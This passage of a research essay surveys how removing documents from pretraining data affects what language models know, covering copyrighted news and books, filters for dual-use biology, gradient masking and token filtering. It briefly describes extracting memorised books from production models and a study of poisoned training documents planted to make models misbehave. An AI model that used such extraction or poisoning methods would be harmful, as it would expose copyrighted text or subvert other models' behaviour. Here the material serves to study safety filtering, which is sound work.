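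Fan and colleagues acknowledge that models of this size learn limited knowledge and give noisy results. It is hard to say which way this biases the comparison. A larger model can learn more of the details found only in the original article, so it may lose more when a developer removes the article. It also learns more from facts that appear only a few times in its training data, so the remaining reprints and retellings may make up for more of the loss.

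How much removal hurts a model should also depend on how much other text there is. de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, studied this for Norwegian, which has far less written text than English. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 40 billion words without publishers' books and newspapers, and on 82 billion words with them. The publishers' texts made up roughly a third of the larger collection, much more than the 8% in Fan and colleagues' experiment. Adding both books and newspapers tended to improve performance across 28 tasks, while adding fiction seemed to harm it.

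The Norwegian models all trained for the same number of steps, so those using the smaller collection went through it about three times, compared with about twice for the larger one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied text of any kind. Many of the tasks also measure skills such as translation and summarizing, so the result is weak evidence of which facts a model loses.

### Reciting a book

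Books are a harder case for the claim that derivative texts carry the same knowledge. People quote and discuss a famous novel all over the web, but hardly anyone reproduces it in full except in pirated copies. If a model can recite a book, it is unclear whether it learned the text from the book or from the quotations.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how likely 14 models were to reproduce passages word for word from 200 books in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of the text sampled at random from the whole collection. But it had memorized almost all of *1984* and of the first Harry Potter book, part of a series that other researchers have tried to make a model unlearn. It could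 reproduce less than half a percent of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered nearly the full text of two in-copyright books from one of the four commercial models they tested, although most of their experiments recovered no more than a tenth of a book.

A book's fame seems to affect how much of it a model can recite, and quotations on the web may be part of the reason. But a comparison with Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, suggests that quotations alone do not let a model recite a book. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4 on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Two Llama models that had trained on the book could reproduce passages unique to it. Phi 4 could reproduce text in only four small areas, all of them famous quotations,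 including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. The book is itself a derivative text in these places, and leaving it out of training does not remove the many other pages that contain the same quotations.

Phi 4 and Llama differ in many other ways, so comparing them is less controlled than training one model twice. In a second check, the researchers tested the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. The models could reproduce only copyright notices and popular quotations. This shows that the method does not falsely detect memorization by chance. The check cannot show how much a model learns from reviews and quotations, because hardly anyone could have written about these books before that cutoff.

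A publisher's paywall does not guarantee that a book stays out of training data. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss tested whether OpenAI's models recognised text from 34 O'Reilly Media books. On paywalled text, GPT-4o scored 82% on a measure where guessing would score 50%. All the books were also in LibGen, a large pirate library, so a developer who blocked only the publisher's website could still have collected them. The test does not show where the text came from.

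### Why wording is easier to remove than facts

The difference between Phi 4 and Llama makes sense given how a model produces a passage. It has to choose the right token at every step, so the probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a passage of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 90%. The probability of getting all 50 right is

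$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$$

If a model assigns each correct token a 90% probability, its chance of reciting a 100-token passage exactly is about 0.003%. To recite a long passage reliably, a model must be almost certain of every token, including those where the author could just as well have chosen another word. For ordinary prose, that nearly always means the model has trained on the same wording or something very close to it.

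Stating a fact takes far fewer tokens than reproducing a passage. If "14 °C" is three tokens long and each has a probability of 90%, the model gives the moss's temperature correctly 73% of the time. Training on the blog post, the review article and the gardening forum makes "14" more likely after a question about the moss. But the finding is worded differently in each, so they do little to help the model reproduce the botanist's sentence.

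Fan and colleagues' results fit this, but only loosely. They gave their models the openings of up to 12,800 Times articles and measured the longest run of text that each continuation shared with the real article. In models trained without the opted-out sites, these runs were 6% to 8% shorter on average for all three opening lengths tested. The change is small, partly because models of this size reproduce little text verbatim. It is still better evidence than the drop of 14 questions on the test of facts, because it comes from many more articles and is consistent across the three lengths.

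### Knowing what is in a book

None of this shows whether a model that never trained on a book knows what happens in it. Researchers often use a test from *Speak, Memory*, a 2023 paper about which books OpenAI's models know. They hide a character's name in a short passage from a novel and ask the model to fill it in. In that paper, the models did better on books whose passages appeared more often on the web, so it was unclear whether they had learned the names from the books themselves.

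Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, used the same test to estimate how much a model gains from having the full text. They compared 6,349 books in Books3 with 6,567 that are not. A simple comparison could mislead because the books people pirate may also be the ones they discuss, so the researchers used the year of publication. Books3 contains far more books from some years than from others, probably because the pirate library behind it was more active in those years. If the year affects a model's score only by making a book more or less likely to be in Books3, they can estimate the effect of having the text from differences between years.

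By this estimate, having a book in Books3 raised accuracy by 21% to 23% for OpenAI's GPT models and by 7% to 9% for the larger Llama model, Claude and Gemini. The effect was larger for less popular books, as measured by reviews on Goodreads. Jia and Nagaraj conclude that other texts partly substitute for a popular book, so having the book itself adds less.

Sag argues in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that the gain is an artefact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. The narrow definition matters if the question is how much pirated books improve a model in general, but it matters less here because the aim is to find out what the model knows about a particular book. The method is a more serious concern. Books from some years may be discussed more online than others for reasons unrelated to Books3, and the estimate would then attribute knowledge from the web to the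 full text. Most of the developers have also not said whether they used Books3, so its effect on their models is inferred from the scores.

The test also doesn't separate memory of a book's wording from knowledge of its facts. One passage, from *The Lightning Thief*, mentions the emotions of satyrs, and the missing name is Grover, the satyr in that story. A model could produce the answer from memory of the passage or from training on a fan page about the characters. The test is therefore a poor way to tell whether a model trained on the book, though it illustrates how much a model can learn from a fan page.

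The 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed a detectable gain from having a book in Books3, but the 8-billion-parameter model did not. If small models learn so little from a book's full text, Fan and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter models may have been too small to show what a larger model would lose without the newspapers. The losses would probably be greatest for articles that nobody republished or discussed, just as the full text mattered most for less popular books.

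## Filtering dual-use biology by subject matter

Filtering by subject matter targets derivative texts as well as primary sources. The strongest evidence that it works comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a paper that O'Brien and colleagues released in August 2025 and presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They trained the same model from scratch with and without documents on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications.

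The researchers used an existing test, WMDP-Bio, to define the unwanted knowledge. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on proxy knowledge, written by experts. The test comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same dual-use subjects and 66,360 on general biology, which the researchers could use as labelled examples to build a filter.

### Two stages of filtering

The filter starts with a list of keywords. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract technical terms from 15,231 of the dual-use papers and then discard any terms unrelated to biological risk. They kept a term only if dual-use papers made up at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers, which left 6,178 terms. The filter flags any document that contains two or more of them.

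A classifier can then review the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, and the researchers worried that a classifier trained on them would not recognise the same knowledge in a lecture, a news article or an exam. They therefore had a smaller Llama model rewrite each dual-use paper in all three forms and trained the classifier on these derivative texts too. They also made it err heavily towards removal by returning a document only if it scored below about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

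The study compares two main versions of the filter. The *strong filter* skips the classifier and deletes every document the keyword list flags. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The *weak filter* treats the pretraining data the same way but uses the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

On labelled test documents, the keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. The recall figure may overstate how well the list catches derivative texts. Three quarters of the dual-use documents in this test were rewritten versions, and Llama's instructions for the articles and lectures were to keep all the technical terminology, which is what the list matches. People who explain a paper on a forum often leave that terminology out. The classifier cannot catch the documents that the list misses, because it receives only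 those the list has flagged.

A second test added web pages, but the researchers took them from pages the list had flagged, so they could not show what the list misses on the web. They do show how often the list flags pages wrongly, as Llama 3.3 70B judged that only about 11% of roughly 75,000 flagged pages contained the unwanted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure recall or precision on the actual training data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

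### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text. The last 50 billion, used for annealing, were half web text and half more specialised material, including scientific papers, Wikipedia and examples of instructions with answers. The researchers included a lot of science so that the unfiltered model would score well enough for a drop to be visible. The filtered models repeated some of their remaining data to reach the same token count. All other settings were identical, so the filtering should account for any difference larger than the noise between training runs.

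The researchers tested the models closed-book in two ways. The first was an 868-question multiple-choice test that excluded questions other models could answer from the options alone. The second was a 1,076-question completion test, in which the model rates how likely each answer is without seeing the alternatives. Guessing would score 25% on either test. The table also includes an *extra-weak filter*, which uses the classifier in both stages and removes only documents that score above 0.5. Its results come from the download page for the unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, published by EleutherAI, the research group that led the project.

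| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed | Multiple choice | Completion | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Extra-weak | 0.94% | 2.02% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Weak | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

Filtering hardly changed general ability, measured as the average score on four tests of factual knowledge, common sense and reading. The weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it probably doesn't mean that filtering improved the model. On the test of factual knowledge, the strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1.

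On the completion test, the strong filter brought the model down to chance. This effect is much clearer than any Fan and colleagues found when they removed publishers, although the studies used different tests and Fan and colleagues' models were much smaller. On the multiple-choice test, the model with the strong filter still scored 10 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model, so it kept more than half of the above-chance score.

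O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model further on almost 100,000 other multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points and the gap between them stayed the same, so unfamiliarity with exam questions does not explain the drop.

Another experiment suggests that some of the filtered model's remaining score may not come from knowing the right answers. The researchers had a language model rewrite the dual-use papers to include false information, then added the rewritten papers to the annealing data. They expected this to lower the filtered model's scores, but it raised them on several tests. They suspect that the rewritten papers made the model familiar enough with the subject to pick out plausible answers.

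The unfiltered model's score was also relatively low. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scored 64.6% on the same 868 questions. O'Brien and colleagues attribute such gaps mostly to the other models' much larger training sets. A larger training set would also contain more documents that the filter missed, so a model trained on it may not drop to chance after filtering.

### Further training on the removed subject

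O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on the dual-use papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model. For comparison, the researchers suppressed the knowledge in the unfiltered model after training, using a method that disrupts the model's internal activity when the subject comes up. With further training, its scores soon returned to their original level. The researchers estimated that filtering withstood more than ten times as much further training as existing methods.

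They also trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. This undid the suppression in the suppressed models but did not change the filtered models' scores. If the filtered models had learned the knowledge and merely failed to show it, the unrelated training might have brought it back in them too, so the result suggests that most of the knowledge was missing.

Even so, 300 million tokens is not much text, as the paper points out, and how durable filtering appears depends on what is measured. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in and measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers. Their one-billion-parameter model, trained on data without most medical pages, needed only about 100,000 tokens of such papers to match an unfiltered model. The two results need not conflict, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by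 learning their vocabulary and style, without knowing the answers to exam questions.

The study's lead author, O'Brien (2026), now worries that it "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering". He still thinks filtering can prevent learning, but considers it insufficient by itself for open-weight models, partly because they can use information that someone puts in the prompt.

### Which documents the filter removed

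The appendix to *Deep Ignorance* describes the documents removed in annealing. Most came from Semantic Scholar, a collection of scientific papers, and many of the others were web pages. Far fewer came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and most of those appeared to be false positives, such as a question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

The appendix prints two randomly chosen removed documents from each source, and several are derivative texts. These include a short commentary in a scientific journal on another team's lung transplant paper, an exercise in summarising a news article about deadly viruses, and a Wikipedia article on combining antibiotics. The false positives include a report on oil prices that mentions Covid and an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of the pandemic.

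The appendix counts only what the filter removed, so its figures cannot show that models learn dual-use biology from papers and hardly at all from forums.

The counts partly reflect how much of each source was in the data. Semantic Scholar supplied 31 million of the 89 million annealing documents and StackExchange 2.5 million, so Semantic Scholar would lead even if the filter removed the same share of both. The filter is also more likely to catch papers, because its keywords come from papers. A forum post that explains a result in everyday words may stay in the data and so be missing from the count.

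A document's effect on the model also depends on the rest of its training data. As in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies, the hundredth paper on a well-covered subject may add little, but one clear explanation in different words may make the knowledge much easier to use.

Annealing also supplied only 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens. EleutherAI reports that the unfiltered model scored 36.1% on the completion test before annealing, when it had seen only web text, and 36.3% afterwards. By this measure, the model had learned nearly everything it would know about the subject before it reached the Semantic Scholar collection. The knowledge could still have come from scientific papers, since web text contains them too, but the number of papers removed in annealing is not evidence that it did.

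The multiple-choice score rose from 38.3% to 43.0% during annealing. The added papers may have taught the model something, or the many question-and-answer examples may have made it better at taking exams. A model with filtered web text and an unfiltered annealing stage would help measure what the annealing documents contribute, but EleutherAI did not release one.

### A small share of documents, or a small number?

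O'Brien and colleagues also tried to explain why filtering seems to work better for biology than for toxic language. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness without any precise information, whereas scientific knowledge is precise and "arises only from a small subset of training documents".

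If only a few documents contain a fact, a developer could find and delete them, and the rest of the web would not supply it. This possibility is the most direct challenge to the view that derivative texts keep removed knowledge available.

The extra-weak filter partially tests the hypothesis. It removed about a ninth as many pretraining documents as the strong filter, but lowered the average score on the two tests of proxy knowledge by 6.0 points, compared with 9.8 for the strong filter. Removing less than 1% of the pretraining documents and 2% of the annealing documents therefore produced about 60% of the strong filter's effect, which supports the hypothesis.

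The other 40% came from documents that the classifier had rated as probably harmless. Some may have stated the relevant facts in passing, and others may have supplied background biology that helped the model work out an answer or rule out the wrong ones. Each filter had only one training run, so the 60% is approximate, but the two filters differ by about 50 questions on the completion test, which is probably too many to be chance.

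A small share of a huge collection is still a lot of text. The pretraining data contained 410 million documents, so 0.94% is almost 4 million, more than 150 times the number of papers in the WMDP-Bio dual-use collection. The moss's temperature appeared in only 201 documents, a tiny share of any training set, and 200 of them were derivative texts. The hypothesis would count against the importance of derivative texts only if the documents in the small subset were mainly primary sources.

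*Deep Ignorance* does not test that, because its filters removed papers, commentaries, encyclopedia articles and news together. A test would need a model trained without the original papers but with everything written about them. If it scored as low as the filtered models, removing primary sources would be enough for this subject. If it scored close to the unfiltered model, the derivative texts would be supplying the knowledge. The compute contract for the pretraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* was $476,000, which gives an idea of what such a test would cost.

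Rathi and Radford give a reason to doubt that the relevant text is confined to a few documents. They note that GPT-2, an early model trained on English pages, learned basic French from phrases quoted in them. Their comparison of document and token filtering, in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, also suggests that relevant text is spread more widely.

After document filtering, the largest model predicted medical papers only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing, and after token filtering, only as well as one trained with less than a seven-thousandth. This suggests that much of what a model learns about medicine comes from short passages in documents that a document filter keeps.

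The comparison has limits. Each filter used the setting that best balanced its own precision and recall, so the token filter may have removed more of the medical text. Medicine is also a much broader subject than dual-use biology, and people mention it in passing far more often. Both filters reduced the model's scores on multiple-choice medical exams to about chance, so document filtering may be enough to make a model of this size fail an exam even if it leaves many medical passages in the data.

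Another objection, from a commenter on O'Brien's posts, is that a capable model might reconstruct the missing knowledge from general science, which a filter has to leave in if the model is to be useful. A 6.9-billion-parameter model that can barely answer the questions to begin with is a poor test of this. The objection is more serious now than when O'Brien and colleagues ran their experiments, because newer models can combine facts without writing out their reasoning.

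### Anthropic's one-third reduction

Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month and found a much smaller drop in accuracy. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on an equal number of unfiltered examples.

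On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the larger test to which WMDP-Bio belongs, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, although accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. They subtract the 25% that guessing would score, because a model with no knowledge would still get that many right. The share of the above-chance score that remained is

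$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 67\%$$

So filtering removed one third of the above-chance score. The calculation is reasonable but imprecise, because it divides one small number by another. If the margins are standard errors, the reduction could easily be anywhere from about 28% to 39%.

The two studies look more alike under the same formula. On the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, including those that models can guess from the options, the strong filter in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 39.9%, leaving 54% of the above-chance score. Chen and colleagues report no completion test, the type of test on which the *Deep Ignorance* filters did best.

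Their filter caused no significant drop in general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics or harmless chemistry and biology. But they chose its threshold after comparing several, and a stricter one might have removed more of the unwanted knowledge but done more damage to the rest.

Four of the five explanations for what a model still knows after removal could account for the remaining 5.8 points. The fifth, that the model looked up the text, seems unlikely because the model answered multiple-choice questions and the study mentions no search tool.

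Shortcuts in the test could account for much of the remaining score above chance. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that a model can guess from the options, but Chen and colleagues do not mention doing so. The score was so close to chance that even a modest advantage from guessing would explain much of the difference.

The filter may also have missed documents, whether copies of primary sources or derivative texts. Its classifier scored 0.94 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. But the test documents were exam answers written by a language model, and real web pages are far more varied. A different classifier scored 0.96 on the same documents, yet when the researchers added it to the filter as a second step, the trained model did slightly better on the weapons questions than it would have with no filtering. Chen and colleagues suggest that the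 artificial documents differed too much from the real ones, so the 0.94 is weak evidence of how much the chosen filter caught.

The model may also have worked out some answers from related facts, since its knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology was intact. The study reports neither the model's score when shown only the answer options nor a search of the filtered data for the facts behind the questions the model still got right. Without these, there is no way to tell how much of the 5.8 points came from derivative texts.

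## What incomplete filters leave in the training data

Chen and colleagues did not know which documents their filter had missed, so they could not tell what the model had learned from them. Other researchers have controlled what the filter misses, some by training the same model on narrowly filtered data and again on broadly filtered data, and others by leaving a known amount of unwanted text in the data.

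### Wikipedia without its biology articles

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep biology out. They labelled each article with only the topic that Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest. Their *weak filter* removed the articles labelled biology, which held 3.7% of the tokens. Their *strict filter* also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models spent more of their training on the remaining subjects.

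The researchers then measured each model's *loss*, or how badly it predicts text, on articles they had held back from training. Because the same drop in loss takes far more training near the end than at the start, Shilov and colleagues converted each loss into the share of the full training compute an unfiltered model would need to match it on the same articles.

| Articles to predict | Weak filter | Strict filter |
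|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 4% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 93% | 33% |
| Culture, geography, history | 110% | 115% |

Both filters reduced the model's knowledge of biology to about what it would have had after 5% of its training. Deleting neighbouring articles as well, as the strict filter did, only lowered this to 4%, so those articles seem to have taught the model little about biology. But deleting them badly damaged its knowledge of their own subjects.

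In the same study, Shilov and colleagues got a consistent result when they trained the filtered models further on text that included biology articles. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million biology tokens to match the unfiltered one, and the strictly filtered model needed 92 million.

Neither result shows how much biology the filtered models had learned. After 5% of its training, a model has already learned a good deal of English and the usual layout of an encyclopedia article, which helps it predict an article on any subject.

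Wikipedia is also easy to filter, because its editors try to give each subject one article. If they had written one on the botanist's moss, deleting it would remove most of Wikipedia's information about the moss. Both filters would keep the botanist's biography, which might mention the 14 °C, but there would be no retellings by bloggers, magazines or gardening forums. The small difference between 5% and 4% is therefore better evidence about neighbouring subjects than about retellings.

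### One Spanish story in a hundred

Shilov and colleagues wanted to control exactly how much the filter missed, so they used a task where no document is ambiguous. They took TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories in simple English, and had a language model translate all of it into Spanish. They then trained 64-million-parameter models on both languages and tried to remove Spanish, while deliberately leaving some Spanish stories in.

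Filtering lost much of its effect when even a few Spanish stories remained in the training data. The Spanish half of the collection has 718 million tokens, so a filter that catches 99% of it still leaves about 7 million tokens.

This test probably exaggerates how quickly a leaky filter fails to keep out facts. Every Spanish story teaches the same common words and grammar, so a random 1% of the stories covers most of what a model needs. Facts are spread less evenly. A filter that missed a random 1% of documents would leave about two of the 201 that state the moss's temperature, and usually none for a fact stated in only five. The test is a better guide to skills and vocabulary, which nearly every document on a subject helps to teach.

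### Confining knowledge to part of the network

Shilov and colleagues' alternative to deleting the unwanted text is *selective gradient masking*. A gradient is the adjustment that training computes for a weight. Before training starts, the researchers reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. They then treat the text in three ways:

- Text that a classifier confidently marks as unwanted can change only the reserved weights.
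- While the model trains on text that the classifier confidently marks as harmless, the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- All remaining text, including anything the classifier is unsure about, trains the whole network as usual.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, which should take the unwanted knowledge with them.

The method tolerates unlabelled documents because the reserved weights specialise early. For example, once they have become good at Spanish, an unlabelled Spanish story mostly changes them and leaves the other weights with less to learn. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring the gradients that unlabelled stories produced in each part of the network. Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English stories did. In the other weights, the gradients were similar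 in size for both languages, so gradient size does not fully explain why the method works.

In one run, the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After the researchers zeroed the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. A plain filter would have to catch about 99.9% of the Spanish to match that result. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of masking, because for simplicity the researchers left out a correction they used elsewhere for artificially high losses after zeroing.

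On Wikipedia, masking reduced the model's knowledge of biology to that of an unfiltered model given 1% of the training, compared with 5% and 4% for the filters. Masking preserved more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than the strict filter but much less than the weak one, at 62%. It also made training less efficient, since the model's general knowledge only matched that of an unfiltered model trained with 95% of the compute.

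The models were tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well they predicted text. The Spanish stories that the classifier missed were also a random sample, so they resembled the ones it caught. The derivative texts that a real filter misses, such as a forum post without any technical terms, often look different from the ones it catches, and nobody knows whether the reserved weights would absorb them equally well.

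*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a successor method on more realistic material. The method adds a small removable module to the network for each restricted subject. The models had 800 million parameters and were trained on general text plus a small amount of specialist text about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp programming. In one experiment, half of the training data had no labels, so a filter left about half of the specialist text in. The filtered model still predicted the restricted subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. For the model with removable modules, the figure was 60%.

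Deleting half of the documents on a subject reduced the model's training on it by only about 15%. If a subject's derivative texts are as informative as its primary sources and at least as numerous, deleting every primary source might have no greater effect.

Anthropic, which supported the work, has not tested the modules at the scale of its leading models or used them in Claude. It also warns that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method, including filtering, to separate.

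### Medical phrases in harmless pages

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, even when the unwanted fact takes up half a sentence. Rathi and Radford's examples of training pages include a description of the mould on soft cheese and an article about a water-saving greenhouse that mentions *E. coli* on vegetables. A strict document filter might delete both pages, and a lenient one would keep both in full. Token filtering can remove the few relevant words and keep the rest.

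Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens in two ways. They either left the tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. The classifier that picks the tokens uses the text on both sides, because a word such as "virus" could belong to medicine or to computing. This context should also help it catch paraphrases, though it may still miss a retelling in everyday words.

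Token filtering with placeholders set the 1.8-billion-parameter model back by a factor of more than 7,000 in compute on medical text, compared with about 30 for document filtering. Rathi and Radford also had the models answer common health questions in their own words. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, while document filtering reduced them less. Both filtered models had scored at about chance on the multiple-choice exams, which did not detect some of the knowledge that remained after document filtering.

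The factor of 7,000 is less exact than it looks. If training data grew in proportion to model size, as is usual in such experiments, the smallest unfiltered model used roughly 1/900 as much compute as the largest, so the figure appears to be extrapolated beyond the models that Rathi and Radford trained. They also prepared the medical test text by removing tokens classified as unrelated to medicine, using the same method that produced the token classifier's training labels. This concentrates the test on the kind of token the filter removes.

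Glarou and Jaggi tested the two approaches separately, using a document filter that removed 20% of the training text and a token filter that removed 15%. At the largest size, the token filter also removed 20%. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on the correct answers to medical and biology questions.

| Model size | Document filter: medicine | Document filter: biology | Token filter: medicine | Token filter: biology |
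|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 2.61 | 0.72 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 0.44 | 3.04 | 1.01 |

At the three smaller sizes, the token filter removed less text than the document filter but raised the medical loss almost twice as much. This supports the idea that a lot of medical knowledge is in pages that a document filter keeps. But the token filter also did more damage to knowledge of biology, which the researchers wanted to preserve. Under both filters, the medical loss rose about three to four times as much as the biology loss. By this measure, token filtering was stronger but not clearly more selective. Rathi and Radford had found it more selective when they compared the two filters across a range of settings.

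### Measuring what a filter misses

Precision is fairly easy to measure, because someone can read a sample of the documents that the filter flagged. To measure recall, they also have to find the unwanted documents that it let through. Suppose 1% of a million documents are unwanted, and a filter has a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, the figures Shilov and colleagues cite for O'Brien and colleagues' classifier. The filter deletes about 22,000 documents and leaves 200 unwanted ones among the remaining 978,000. Someone reading those at random would have to read almost 5,000, on average, for each unwanted one they found.

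Researchers usually measure recall on a prepared set in which unwanted documents are common. On labelled web pages, Rathi and Radford's document classifier had an F1 of 0.94 and their token classifier had an F1 of 0.89. If precision and recall were equal, the document classifier would miss about 6% of medical pages. Other language models labelled the pages, so a medical page that both they and the classifier judged non-medical does not count as a miss.

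*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a safety classifier to select web documents for added commentary, and the classifier had very low precision in its most severe category. A second rating of 975 documents from that category confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% harmless, including chemical safety sheets and records of who owns a web domain. Of 1,000 documents that the classifier had rated harmful but less than severe, only three turned out to be severe. Both samples came from documents it had flagged, so they don't measure how many harmful documents it had passed as harmless.

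To see how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford switched some of the classifier's labels at random and trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, which raises recall but lowers precision. In the experiments, this kept out more medical knowledge but also worsened the models' knowledge of other subjects.

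### Larger models and leftover documents

A filter that works for a small model might fail for a large one. Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, so they could learn more from the same leftover documents. Shilov and colleagues raise this worry, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples a filter misses. However, Rathi and Radford's own measurements show filtering becoming more effective as models get larger.

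Shilov and colleagues cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which tested training documents planted to make a model misbehave. Nearly the same number of documents worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times more clean text. If knowledge behaved the same way, a filter that misses a fixed share of documents would become less useful as training sets grow, because it would miss more documents. But a planted behaviour is very different from knowledge of biology, and the planted documents were designed to have an effect.

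An experiment with image generators suggests the opposite. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) varied the share of unsafe pictures in the training data. When 1.2% of the pictures were unsafe, models trained on one million and eight million pictures produced unsafe images about equally often. When both collections contained the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, the model trained on the smaller collection produced unsafe images more often. In that setting, the rate of unsafe outputs depended on the proportion of unsafe pictures rather than their number. Even with no flagged pictures in the data, 16.6% of the outputs were unsafe, perhaps because the model could combine harmless elements into unsafe scenes. Most of the prompts were written to provoke such images. All the models were the same size, so the study doesn't show what happens with larger models.

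The most relevant evidence for the worry comes from *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which mixed biographies of invented people, like those Allen-Zhu and Li used, into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about the people when the biographies made up 25% or less of its training text, and learned steadily more as their share rose above 30%. Longer training barely helped. At a 20% share, the model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still answered almost no questions correctly.

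When Gu and colleagues kept the share fixed and enlarged the model, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size and then jumped above 60%. Their explanation is that a small model has limited room and lowers its loss more by learning common patterns in web text than by storing rare facts, while a larger model has room for both. Larger models therefore need a smaller share, and the researchers found the same pattern for facts taken from Wikipedia.

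A developer could thus test a filter on a small model, find that the model lacks the knowledge, and then train a larger model that learns it from the same leftover documents. The shares in this experiment are far higher than any filter would leave, but the biographies were spread across 320,000 people. How often each fact recurs matters more than the total amount of text. Gu and colleagues found that rewriting the material more compactly helped models learn it, because each fact then appeared more often in the same number of tokens. Short derivative texts have much the same effect, since forty half-sentence mentions of the moss take up less space than one copy of the paper and repeat its main finding forty times.

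Rathi and Radford found evidence for filtering at several model sizes. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with both document and token filtering. It widened even though the larger models trained on more data, which presumably contained more text that the filters had missed. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter raised the medical loss by about the same amount at every size. This constant gap in loss can still be a growing gap in compute, because a large model needs much more additional compute than a small one to lower its loss by a given amount.

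Roland and colleagues extended the range to 5 billion parameters, with complete labels. They kept the virology papers and removed the specialist text on the other three subjects. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an unfiltered one on those three subjects. They suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works, which they can do without the removed text. Large models have already learned that, so more of their improvement must come from text about the subject.

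This experiment also comes unusually close to removing primary sources and keeping derivative texts. The removed material on cybersecurity and nuclear physics consisted of research papers and reports. Most of the general text was educational web pages, and pages explaining nuclear physics to students presumably stayed in. These pages did not make up for the missing papers, but the researchers only tested how well the models predicted more papers of the same kind. A model could do badly on that test because it lacked the field's vocabulary and conventions, even if it had learned the main findings from the web.

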